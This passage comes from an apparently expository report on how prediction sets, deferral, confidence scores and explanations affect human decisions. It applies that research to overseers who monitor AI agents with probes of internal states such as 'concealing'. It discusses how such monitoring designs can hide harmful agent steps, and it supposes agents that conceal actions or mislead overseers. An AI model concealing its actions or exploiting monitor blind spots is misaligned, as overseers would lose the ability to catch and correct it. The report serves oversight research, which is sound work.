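Another difference is that people in the photograph trials only had to choose a label, and every wrong label counted the same, whether it was almost right or absurd. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by counting the steps between the chosen label and the right one in the tree of labels. On hard distorted images, people with the larger sets were 3.4 steps away on average, compared with 4.2 for people with the smaller sets, so even a set too long to be helpful may have steered people towards the right part of the tree.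 For an overseer, the distance between labels matters less than what each label leads them to do. Confusing "following instructions" with "unsure" is harmless if the overseer would let the agent continue either way, but confusing "unsure" with "concealing" could do harm.

Participants also had to choose a label, whereas an overseer can investigate. Sets could therefore be more useful to an overseer than they were in the trials, because a set with several labels might help the overseer see where to look more closely. Cresswell and colleagues found some support for this idea. People without help did worse on the cases for which the model produced larger sets, so set size was a fair guide to which cases people would find hard.

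Zhang and colleagues' results show that long sets don't always mark the cases where people most need help. Without help, people correctly identified about 38% of the distorted images that were easy for the model, but 52% of those that were hardest for it and produced its largest sets. An overseer who investigated only when the set was long would have focused on the images they could already recognise best. Before using set length to direct an overseer's attention, a designer would need to check that long sets occur at the agent's steps that the overseer needs to examine.

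## Restricting choices and handing cases to people

In the photograph trials, people could ignore a prediction set and choose any label they liked. A designer can also make people choose from the set, or use deferral, in which the system settles some cases itself and leaves the rest to a person. Research on human–AI teams often treats these arrangements together, but they give an overseer very different amounts of control. At the drawer step, where the set was {following instructions, unsure}, they would work like this:

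| Arrangement | What the tool does | What the overseer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | shows the set | any of the four labels |
| Forced choice | shows the set | only "following instructions" or "unsure" |
| Deferral | settles the step itself, or passes it on | nothing if the tool settles it, any label if not |

### Searching for the best error rate

When people must choose a label from the prediction set, a low error rate produces long sets, which give them more wrong labels to pick. A high error rate produces short sets that omit the true label more often, and when it is missing, nobody can choose correctly. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, search for the error rate at which people would get the most answers right. The steps below use invented figures for an agent's overseers.

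1. Record how people answer without help, separately for each true label. Suppose that when an agent is really unsure, reviewers say "unsure" 60% of the time, "following instructions" 30% and "concealing" 10%.
2. Estimate how they would answer from a shorter list, by dropping the missing labels and rescaling the rest. Given {following instructions, unsure}, they would say "unsure" 0.60/0.90 = 67% of the time. Given a set without "unsure", they would never say it.
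3. Average these estimates over a sample of labelled cases, once for each possible threshold. A calibration set of 1,000 cases allows only 1,000 different thresholds, so a computer can try them all.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest average, after allowing for sampling error.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on simulated experts, some of them based on people's unaided answers to photographs of ten kinds of object. Those people were right 94.7% of the time. With a classifier that was right 92.8% of the time, the simulated experts were right 98.7% of the time when they chose from conformal sets, compared with 96.7% for the best list of fixed length. On artificial data, an expert who was right 90% of the time was no more or less accurate with the help of a classifier that was right only 30% of the time. The search can keep a poor classifier from reducing people's accuracy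 by choosing sets that contain nearly every label.

The method probably helps less in practice than in the simulations. In the main simulations, an expert's mistakes depended only on the true label, so a photograph that the classifier got wrong was no harder for the expert than any other photograph of the same object, whereas real difficult cases often mislead both. Step 2 also assumes that removing an option doesn't change how people weigh the others, but experiments on choice have often found that it does. When the researchers simulated experts who violated this assumption, the experts still benefited, because accurate classifiers produced many one-label sets that contained the right answer.

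A one-label set leaves the person nothing to decide, though, so some of the gain comes from automation. A set with every label gives the person no help. Straitouri and colleagues point out that if the best sets are all of these two kinds, forced choice amounts to deferral, with the model deciding some cases and the person deciding the rest.

### Forced and free choice with real people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared two versions of a system that shows people a prediction set. In one, people could choose only from the set. In the other, the list ended with "Other", which let them pick any remaining label. The researchers collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 photographs obscured by visual noise, each showing one of 16 kinds of object. They gathered answers for every set the classifier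 could produce, so they could compare the two versions at each error rate.

Forced choice led to higher accuracy at every error rate worth using. When people could choose freely, they sometimes found the right answer outside a set that had omitted it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This doesn't fully explain the measured difference in accuracy, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set, so forced choice wouldn't have prevented them.

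People were also more accurate with shorter sets that contained the truth, except on easy photographs, which supports the reasoning behind the search. But the classifier in this trial was more accurate than people without help, at 84.8% versus 76.0%. Participants saw the same photographs as the classifier and had no private information about them, so one would expect restricting their choices to help.

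### When a set makes a right answer wrong

Prediction sets can raise people's average accuracy and still lead them to get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. If people must choose from the set, every set that omits the true label harms everyone who would have chosen that label alone.

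Nobody can observe this directly, because a person can judge a case for the first time only once. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that shortening a set never turns a right answer wrong as long as the set still contains the right label. Under this assumption, harm comes only from sets that omit the right label. The harm rate is the share of all cases in which the person would be right alone but the set omits the right label. A designer can calculate it from unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

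No experiment can confirm that assumption, because it concerns what one person would have done in two situations. Researchers can test a weaker version, that people do at least as well on average when the set is shorter and still contains the truth, but this gives only a range for the rate of harm. Suppose people alone get 76 of 100 cases right, and the sets omit the truth in 10 cases, 6 of which people would have got right. Those 6 cases are harmed, so the lower bound is 6. People alone would have got 20 of the other 90 cases wrong, so they should get at most 20 wrong with the sets. If all 20 of those errors fall on cases they would have got right alone, 26 cases are harmed, which is the upper bound. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the two bounds was often large.

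To keep harm below a limit, they use conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. For each threshold, the designer counts the calibration cases where it would cause harm, adds one, and divides by the total number of cases plus one. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, a threshold is acceptable if it would cause harm in at most 9 of them, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. This calculation relies on the stronger assumption.

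On the noisy photographs, every threshold that shortened the sets caused some harm, and the most accurate threshold caused more harm than a 1% limit would allow. A designer who wants to protect people's right answers may therefore have to give up some accuracy.

### When the missing label is the dangerous one

Both the search for accuracy and the limit on harm can fail when the problem is rare. Take the earlier example of 1,000 agent runs, 10 of them harmful. Suppose an overseer working alone catches 8 of the 10 and raises false alarms on 50 of the 990 benign runs. The overseer is then right about 948 runs, or 94.8%. If a tool always returns {benign} and the overseer must choose from that set, accuracy rises to 99%, but the overseer can no longer report any harmful run.

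A search for the highest accuracy would select the tool that always returns {benign}. A 1% limit on counterfactual harm wouldn't rule it out either, because the 8 lost detections are only 0.8% of all runs. Among harmful runs alone, the harm rate is 80%. A designer could set a separate limit for harmful runs or give each kind of error its own weight. Straitouri and colleagues treat all wrong answers as equally harmful and leave such weights to future work.

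At the drawer step, forced choice would prevent an overseer from answering "concealing", even if they knew that the agent had reported reading a deleted folder. Their private information would have no effect on the answer. According to the 2022 paper on the search, experts may need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. But an overseer has to recognise those circumstances, and a short, confident set may discourage them from looking.

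Adding people doesn't remove the danger if the set is used to decide whose opinion counts. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) simulate a team in which a program selects the experts whose answers count for each photograph, dropping anyone whose initial answer lies outside the conformal set. The selected experts did better than random groups, but in oversight this selection could remove the one reviewer who suspected the label missing from the set.

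A designer could make forced choice safer by adding "concealing" to every set. The overseer could then always report it, but its presence in a set would no longer carry any information. Restricting only the labels, not the overseer's actions, would also help, because the overseer could still investigate a step whose set looks harmless.

### Starting from the person's own list

Another way to protect what people know is to have them answer first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person lists the plausible labels, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The designer sets how often the AI must keep the true label when the person has listed it, and how often it must add the true label when the person has missed it.

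The method needs two thresholds. One comes from calibration cases in which the person's list contained the truth, and applies to labels the person listed. The other comes from the remaining cases and applies to labels the person left out. Suppose a listed label needs a probability of at least 0.10 to stay, and an unlisted one needs at least 0.50 to enter. At the drawer step, a suspicious overseer lists {unsure, concealing}:

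| Label | Probability | Listed by the overseer? | Needed | In the final set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.55 | no | 0.50 | yes |
| Unsure | 0.25 | yes | 0.10 | yes |
| Concealing | 0.15 | yes | 0.10 | yes |
| Other | 0.05 | no | 0.50 | no |

"Concealing" stays in the set because the overseer suspected it, even though it wasn't in the ordinary conformal set. The two rates are still averages over all labels, so a tool could meet both while often removing a rare label.

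On the noisiest photographs, lists of people's two most common answers contained the truth 80% of the time. The revised sets contained it 90% of the time and were shorter, with 1.49 labels on average. The AI alone needed 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The AI kept about 95% of the true labels that people had listed and recovered about 70% of those they had missed, which gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%. (The table of results presents the 70% as the permitted rate of failure, but the coverage figures fit only if it is the recovery rate.)

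The revised sets were shorter when the AI was better. In a test with synthetic medical records, sets of one diagnosis contained the right one 71% of the time. GPT-5 raised this to 91% with an average of 1.59 diagnoses per set, while the weaker GPT-4o raised it to 90% with an average of 2.84.

Nobody used the revised sets to make a decision. The photograph lists combined several people's existing answers, and the medical lists came from a rule-based diagnostic system. The tests therefore show that the method can produce better sets, but not whether people make better decisions with them.

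In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) tested people's decisions. Fifty participants each did 20 trials in which they estimated how many shapes of one kind appeared in a cluttered image. They saw the image for one second and gave a range of three numbers. An AI that had analysed a noisy copy of the image then showed them its own set. They saw the image again for half a second and revised their range. The AI then updated its set, and the participants gave a final range.

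With one of the three versions of the AI, people whose first range was right abandoned the right number in 35.3% of trials in which the AI left it out of a set, compared with 5.1% of other trials. With another version, people who started out wrong found the right number in 35.8% of trials in which the AI supplied it, compared with 6.4% of those in which it didn't. These people were free to ignore the AI, so free choice doesn't prevent counterfactual harm, though it does keep the harm from being automatic.

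The gaps may exaggerate the AI's influence, because images that led the AI to omit the right number may also have made people less sure of their own answers. Comparing versions of the system gives more convincing evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to versions. People abandoned right answers more often with the version that had a looser limit on harm.

The method keeps error rates near their limits by adjusting its thresholds after each problem, once the true answer is known. This works even if people change how they use the AI, which ordinary calibration can't handle. But it needs those true answers, which overseers often lack. Its limits also apply to the error rate across all problems, so they can hide rare harm.

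### When to hand a case over

Deferral avoids giving people bad advice on hard cases by giving them no advice. The basic rule is to hand a case over when the person's expected error is lower than the model's. Here is an invented example with 100 agent steps, sorted by how confident the monitoring tool is:

| Tool's confidence | Steps | Tool's error rate | Overseer's error rate | Who should decide | Expected errors |
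|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 2% | 8% | tool | 1.2 |
| Medium | 25 | 15% | 12% | overseer | 3.0 |
| Low | 15 | 45% | 30% | overseer | 4.5 |

The total is 8.7 errors, compared with 11.7 if the tool decides everything and 12.3 if the overseer does. If errors differ in seriousness, the rule should compare expected losses instead. A step that the tool gives a 98% chance of being harmless may still need to go to the overseer if a mistake would destroy a company's files.

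A designer can combine deferral with prediction sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe a scheme, proposed by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller in 2022, that hands some cases to people during both calibration and use, which shortens the sets for the remaining cases. The sets shrink because hard cases tend to have high conformal scores, so removing them lowers the threshold for the rest. The coverage guarantee applies only to the cases that the system keeps. An overseer would get no set for the deferred steps, where they might most want one.

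### How people respond to a handover

The calculation above assumes that the overseer makes the same errors whether or not the tool has handed over the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used real data from conservation work to test how people's accuracy changes when they are told that the AI has deferred and when they see its prediction. Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction significantly raised their accuracy.

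Perhaps the message made people look more carefully, while showing them a doubtful prediction would have steered them towards a wrong answer. The result raises doubts about prediction sets, which are longest, and supposedly most informative, in the same cases that a deferring system would hand to people. A set might mislead people less than a single wrong answer, but this experiment didn't test sets.

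Clinicians had a more worrying response to missing advice, which was to leave more conditions untreated. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of three conditions, each with its own treatment. One arrangement showed the AI's predictions for all three conditions, and another withheld those likely to cause harm and told clinicians so. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from following bad advice, but clinicians failed to treat more of the conditions that patients had.

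The study assumed that the system could identify which predictions could do harm, whereas a real system would sometimes withhold good predictions and show bad ones. Even under this favorable assumption, withholding predictions shifted the clinicians' errors toward missed problems, the kind of error that matters most for oversight. An overseer who treats a missing warning the way these clinicians treated a missing prediction would let more harmful steps through.

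### Dividing a task between people and an algorithm

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to assign patients to appointments at a fictional hospital so that as many patients as possible would attend. Each task had 20 patients and 10 time slots with two places each. The algorithm placed the patients it was most confident about and left between 5 and 20 to the participant, who had two minutes to place them. A colour-coded grid showed them how likely each patient was to attend each appointment.

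On average, the best results came from leaving 18 of the 20 patients to the person. Results were slightly worse when people had to place all 20, which the researchers attribute to mental load. The best number also depended on how good the participants were:

| Participants | Best number to leave to the person |
|---|---|
| Best 40% | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 15 |
| Worst 40% | 18 |

The best participants did better without the algorithm, so an organisation that applied the average of 18 to everyone would be using it with some people who didn't need it. The figure for the worst participants means little, because they did poorly whenever they had more than ten patients to place, and no number gave reliably better results.

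Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately gave people more accurate attendance figures than the algorithm had, to represent professionals who have more information about their patients than a computer has. The study shows that sharing a task can work when people have better information, but it can't show whether professionals actually have it. The method also needs data on how well each task turned out in order to learn how many decisions to hand over.

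### Whether the overseer is better on the hard cases

Deferral helps only if people do better than the tool on the cases they are given. In the example with 100 steps, suppose the overseer's error rate on the 15 low-confidence steps is 55% instead of 30%. The basic rule would now leave those steps with the tool, for a total of about 11 errors. But a system that hands over every low-confidence step would produce 12.5 errors, more than the 11.7 from using the tool alone.

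Systems often use this cruder rule because it requires no data on people. Ashok and May's probes, for example, give no answer when their confidence is low. The photograph trials gave conflicting results on whether the model's hard cases were also hard for people, so they don't settle whether people would handle low-confidence cases better than the model.

There is even less reason to assume it when an agent is more capable than its overseer. A step might confuse the monitoring tool because it belongs to a long, unfamiliar piece of work, which could confuse the overseer too. Nobody appears to have measured overseers' error rates on the steps where a probe is unsure. Researchers would need steps whose true state they knew, perhaps because they had staged them, and would have to compare the overseers' error rates with the tool's at each level of the tool's confidence.

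A meta-analysis cited by Noorani and colleagues (2025) also found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the stronger partner alone. Deferral cannot help when the tool is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach the overseer. Hu and Su's experiments with peer pressure produced many such cases.

### Time to look further

However, an overseer can pause the agent, read the files it changed or run a test before answering. The tool should therefore be compared with an overseer who has investigated. Someone who is poor at spotting concealment at a glance may still be good at finding evidence of it.

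At the drawer step, continuing had an expected loss of 15 (a 15% chance of losing 100), and investigating had a loss of 5. If an investigation misses some concealment, and the agent does its full damage in those cases, the expected loss from investigating is 5 + 15 × (share of concealment missed). Investigating is therefore better only if it uncovers more than a third of the concealment. If the probability of concealment were 6%, it would have to uncover more than five sixths. At 5% or below, even a perfect investigation would not lower the expected loss.

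This is a good reason to hand suspicious steps to a person, even if their first judgment is no more accurate than the tool's. Handing over a step helps only if the person can get evidence that the tool didn't use. At the drawer step, they can check whether the room has a drawer. If they can only ask the agent what it is doing, an agent that is hiding something can mislead them.

The 2026 study by Noorani and colleagues comes closest to testing this kind of inquiry. In its simulated medical consultations, one language model played the doctor and could ask a second model, playing the assistant, for clarification, revise its list of diagnoses or stop. The two had different information about the patient, so asking questions could reveal something new. But the simulation gave the assistant model no incentive to hide information. In the experiment with real people, the only further evidence available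 was another half-second look at the image.

Investigating also takes time. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues first gave participants 90 seconds per task, and many failed to finish, especially when they had a lot of patients to place. An overseer who receives more alerts than they can investigate would have to judge many of them at a glance. In those cases, deferral would again help only if the overseer's first impressions were better than the tool's.

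## Confidence scores, warnings and explanations

Many AI systems already accompany their answers with a confidence score, a warning that the answer may be wrong, or a short explanation. A prediction set would have to replace these displays or appear beside them. Researchers have tested these displays on thousands of people and measured how much people trust a tool, how often they rely on it, and how accurate their final decisions are. A display can raise trust and reliance without making decisions more accurate.

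### Agreement and judgement

When there are two possible answers, people's accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Here r is how often the tool is right, a is how often people agree with it when it is right, and b is how often they agree when it is wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, and people agree with 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. If a new display makes them agree 10 percentage points more often, whether the tool is right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 85%, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the tool were right only half the time, their accuracy would be 65% with or without the display.

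The gap between a and b shows how well people's reliance matches the tool's reliability. Overseers need to watch this gap as well as accuracy, because a tool that judges 90% of all steps correctly can still misjudge most of the harmful ones. If people agreed with such a tool more often, they would miss more problems even while overall accuracy rose.

Trust can change separately from all of these. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Some saw which words had influenced the program, in either a heat map or a bar chart with the same information. The program felt more predictable to people with heat maps, but they predicted its output no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program, predictions got worse, yet people found it just as predictable as before.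 People who trusted the program more also predicted its output less accurately, after the researchers accounted for other ratings. So a questionnaire about trust can't replace a test of what people do.

### Confidence numbers and hedged answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Below the answer was either nothing or one of five cues: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a worded hint of confidence in the answer.

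The type of display made little difference to people's trust. Trust was slightly higher with plain labels than with percentages (effect size 0.13), and no display differed significantly from showing nothing. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display made no difference, while the effect of correctness on trust was 1.9. However, this comparison combines the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each display, so a label that raised trust when confidence was high and lowered it when confidence was low could appear to have no effect.

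Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest another reason for weak effects. Some users read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. An overseer could misread "90% coverage" in equally varied ways.

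An AI's stated certainty affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with about 208 people, their confidence was roughly a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI expressed high certainty. Two kinds of explanation changed neither people's confidence nor how much they reported relying on the AI.

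*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether such displays improve decisions. In the study, 192 people received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a heat map marking the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could open links and search the web before deciding.

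| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Marked words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so accuracy didn't improve. The single score appears to have narrowed the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones, though none of the differences in this gap or in accuracy were statistically significant. The single score and the step-by-step scores made people less sure of their own answers, with effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.40 respectively.

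People who saw the step-by-step diagram also opened fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no scores. The paper's figures for how often they did so are inconsistent, so the size of the drop is unclear. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside evidence. An overseer who relied on the diagram instead of opening the agent's files would be worse off unless the diagram were at least as informative.

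Written warnings have had mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making their decisions more accurate. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the less personal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which permanent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other warnings reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

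These experiments can't show that confidence scores are useless, because some of the scores contained little information about whether the answer was right, and no way of displaying them could have added it. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence independently of correctness. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's own estimates, and models like it are often overconfident. They also balanced the questions by correctness and amount of uncertainty, which may have weakened any link between the two.

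Better confidence scores may improve decisions. In a 2024 experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they were given information about a classifier's uncertainty than when they saw only its predictions. But even good scores have limits. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier work in which decisions didn't improve because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence, an obstacle that deferral faces too.

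### When the AI alleges a lie

A readout of "concealing" amounts to an accusation, and people may respond differently to accusations than to other advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) recruited 493 people to judge whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work were truthful. Each person judged ten accounts, half truthful and half containing lies. The researchers analysed the answers of the 373 people who passed checks for attention and careless responding.

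A fictitious AI system gave each verdict on a slider from −50 (confident of deception) to +50 (confident of truth), and people then gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The researchers told one group that the system was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and they made its verdicts right about that often. They assigned its confidence at random, so a verdict close to zero was as likely to be right as one at either end of the scale. With the 89% system, the best policy was to agree with it every time and ignore its confidence.

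People's ratings averaged 19.4 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's when it called an account deceptive, but only 5.3 points closer to the deceptive end when it called one true. The AI's verdicts averaged about 25 points from the middle, so people's own ratings must have averaged roughly +19 after a verdict of truth and −5 after an accusation. People largely accepted the AI's verdicts of truth, while its accusations left them close to undecided. Their ratings were closer to the 89% system's accusations (17.0 points away) than to the 54% system's (21.8).

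Loconte and colleagues expected people to follow the accurate system more closely when it was confident. Instead, people's ratings were further from the AI's accusations when the AI was more confident, and the researchers interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations. The scale itself could produce much of the pattern. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account +5 would be 10 points from an accusation at −5 and 50 points from one at −45.

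The harm to people's judgement doesn't depend on that interpretation. Loconte and colleagues measured judgement by the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 89% system scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. People with the 54% system scored 0.57, not significantly better than the system's 0.54.

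Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to move further from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. Loconte and colleagues also point to people's habit of assuming honesty and to the social consequences of a false accusation. They describe a 2021 experiment in which people who could overrule or adjust a lie detector with 69% accuracy brought performance back to chance. In a 2024 experiment they also describe, people who chose to see an AI's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically. An overseer who opens a readout because they already suspect something may therefore react differently from one who sees it at every step.

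People overseeing agents may also have more reason to doubt an accusation than people had in this experiment. Half of the accounts contained lies, so the 89% system's accusations were right about 89% of the time. Concealment is probably much rarer among an agent's steps. If so, most accusations from an equally accurate probe would be wrong, as with the {harmful} sets, which were right only 8% of the time.

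Even so, an 8% chance of concealment would justify a thorough investigation under the losses used for the drawer step. An overseer could reasonably believe that an accusation is probably false and still investigate it. Participants in the experiment could only rate the account, so the experiment can't show whether people who doubt an accusation would also fail to check it.

### Explanations

An explanation might solve this problem by giving people a reason to accept or reject the AI's prediction. Marusich and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 320 people who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

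Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, although the researchers had expected persuasive language to cause this effect. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not change significantly because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, even though people received regular feedback. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

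Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The table shows how the AI's advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

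| Shown with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations led to the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right five times in six. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than confidence alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Differences in overall accuracy between the displays were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped significantly more with written explanations than with confidence alone (p = 0.035).

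AI advice helped people recognise harmless moles but barely helped them catch melanomas, a difference that matters for oversight. Accuracy improved by 6 points overall and by 11 points on harmless moles. Since half of the images showed melanoma, accuracy on those images must have risen by only about 1 point.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice barely affected them, which the researchers attribute to expertise, but accuracy this low could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the expertise explanation somewhat better, because AI advice improved the students' accuracy only when the advice was right.

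In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. In the paper, this display also showed the model's confidence, and its 8-point advantage over written explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A similar improvement could help overseers decide when to investigate, since they would know better when their own judgement was likely to be wrong.

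### A list of diagnoses or one line of reasoning

Radiologists did better with explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). The 101 participants each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. They had either no AI help, a single GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, the ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and "followed" means giving the AI's first diagnosis.

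| Advice | AI's first diagnosis right | Gain over no help | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The reasoning seems to have helped radiologists separate good advice from bad, whereas those given the list usually kept its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering other diagnoses. That would be a serious drawback for prediction sets, and it fits the photograph trials, in which people often chose from the list even when it left out the right answer.

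The list had a disadvantage, though, because asking GPT-4 for different formats also changed its diagnoses. The list's first diagnosis was wrong for 7 of the 20 patients, compared with 4 for step-by-step reasoning, so the last column compares different patients. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy was then 96% with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with a single diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this analysis excludes the patients for whom the advice could make the most difference. The advantage remained in another analysis that kept all patients and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

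The list of five had a fixed length and no coverage guarantee, so it wasn't a conformal set either. It left out the right diagnosis for one patient in five. The cardiologists in Folgado and colleagues' study did better with sets of diagnoses than with single ones, but the advice they received was simulated. The two studies may therefore conflict because their lists included the right diagnosis at different rates, rather than because of how doctors respond to lists.

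Explanations have done better in medical research as a whole. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counted positive effects on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and on decisions in 23 of 34. Only 2 of the 6 studies that measured safety found a positive effect, and 2 found a negative one. These counts treat small and large effects alike, and more trust is a benefit only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it.

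### Matching reliance to reliability

Few of these displays clearly made people better at telling good advice from bad. Marking uncertain words mainly made people agree with the advice more. Neutral explanations had the same effect when people judged students and incomes, and so did written explanations when people judged moles. Confidence labels had small effects on trust. Heat maps made a program seem more predictable but did not help people predict it.

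Step-by-step reasoning has the best recent evidence of improving the match, but only for specialists who could check the reasoning against a scan and their own training. An overseer has less to check against, because they could compare a tool's explanation for choosing "concealing" with the agent's messages and files, but not with the activations themselves. In the radiology trial, people followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right, so an overseer could easily accept a fluent but mistaken account of an agent's internal state.

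Knowing how often a tool is right also seems to help. Loconte and colleagues' participants stayed closer to the 89%-accurate system than to the 54%-accurate one, although they still moved too far from the better system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an earlier study in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. This supports the idea of showing overseers how earlier cases with the same prediction set turned out, but none of the recent experiments described here tested such a display.

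## People judging AI behaviour with readouts of model internals

A confidence score or an explanation comes with an answer that people can judge as right or wrong. A readout of an agent's internals describes the agent, so the overseer has to work out what the description means for the agent's next action. No published experiment appears to have shown overseers a prediction set over an agent's internal concepts and measured what they decided. Some of the closest experiments gave readouts to AI investigators rather than people, some had people check an agent's work without readouts, and some tested a monitor with nobody watching it.

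### Concepts a model must use and concepts a probe finds

How a person can use a displayed concept depends on whether the model relies on it. A concept bottleneck model relies on its concepts by design, because it first predicts a fixed list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

Suppose a company built such a model to approve or block an agent's file transfers. It might predict three concepts, "contains passwords", "goes outside the company" and "the user asked for it", and block any transfer for which only the first two are true. If it blocks a transfer that the overseer knows the user asked for, the overseer can switch "the user asked for it" to "true", and the model will approve it.

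Developers usually train a probe after the agent's model is finished, and the agent can act without the probe's output. If an overseer changes the probe's label from "concealing" to "following instructions", that changes the display but not what the agent does.

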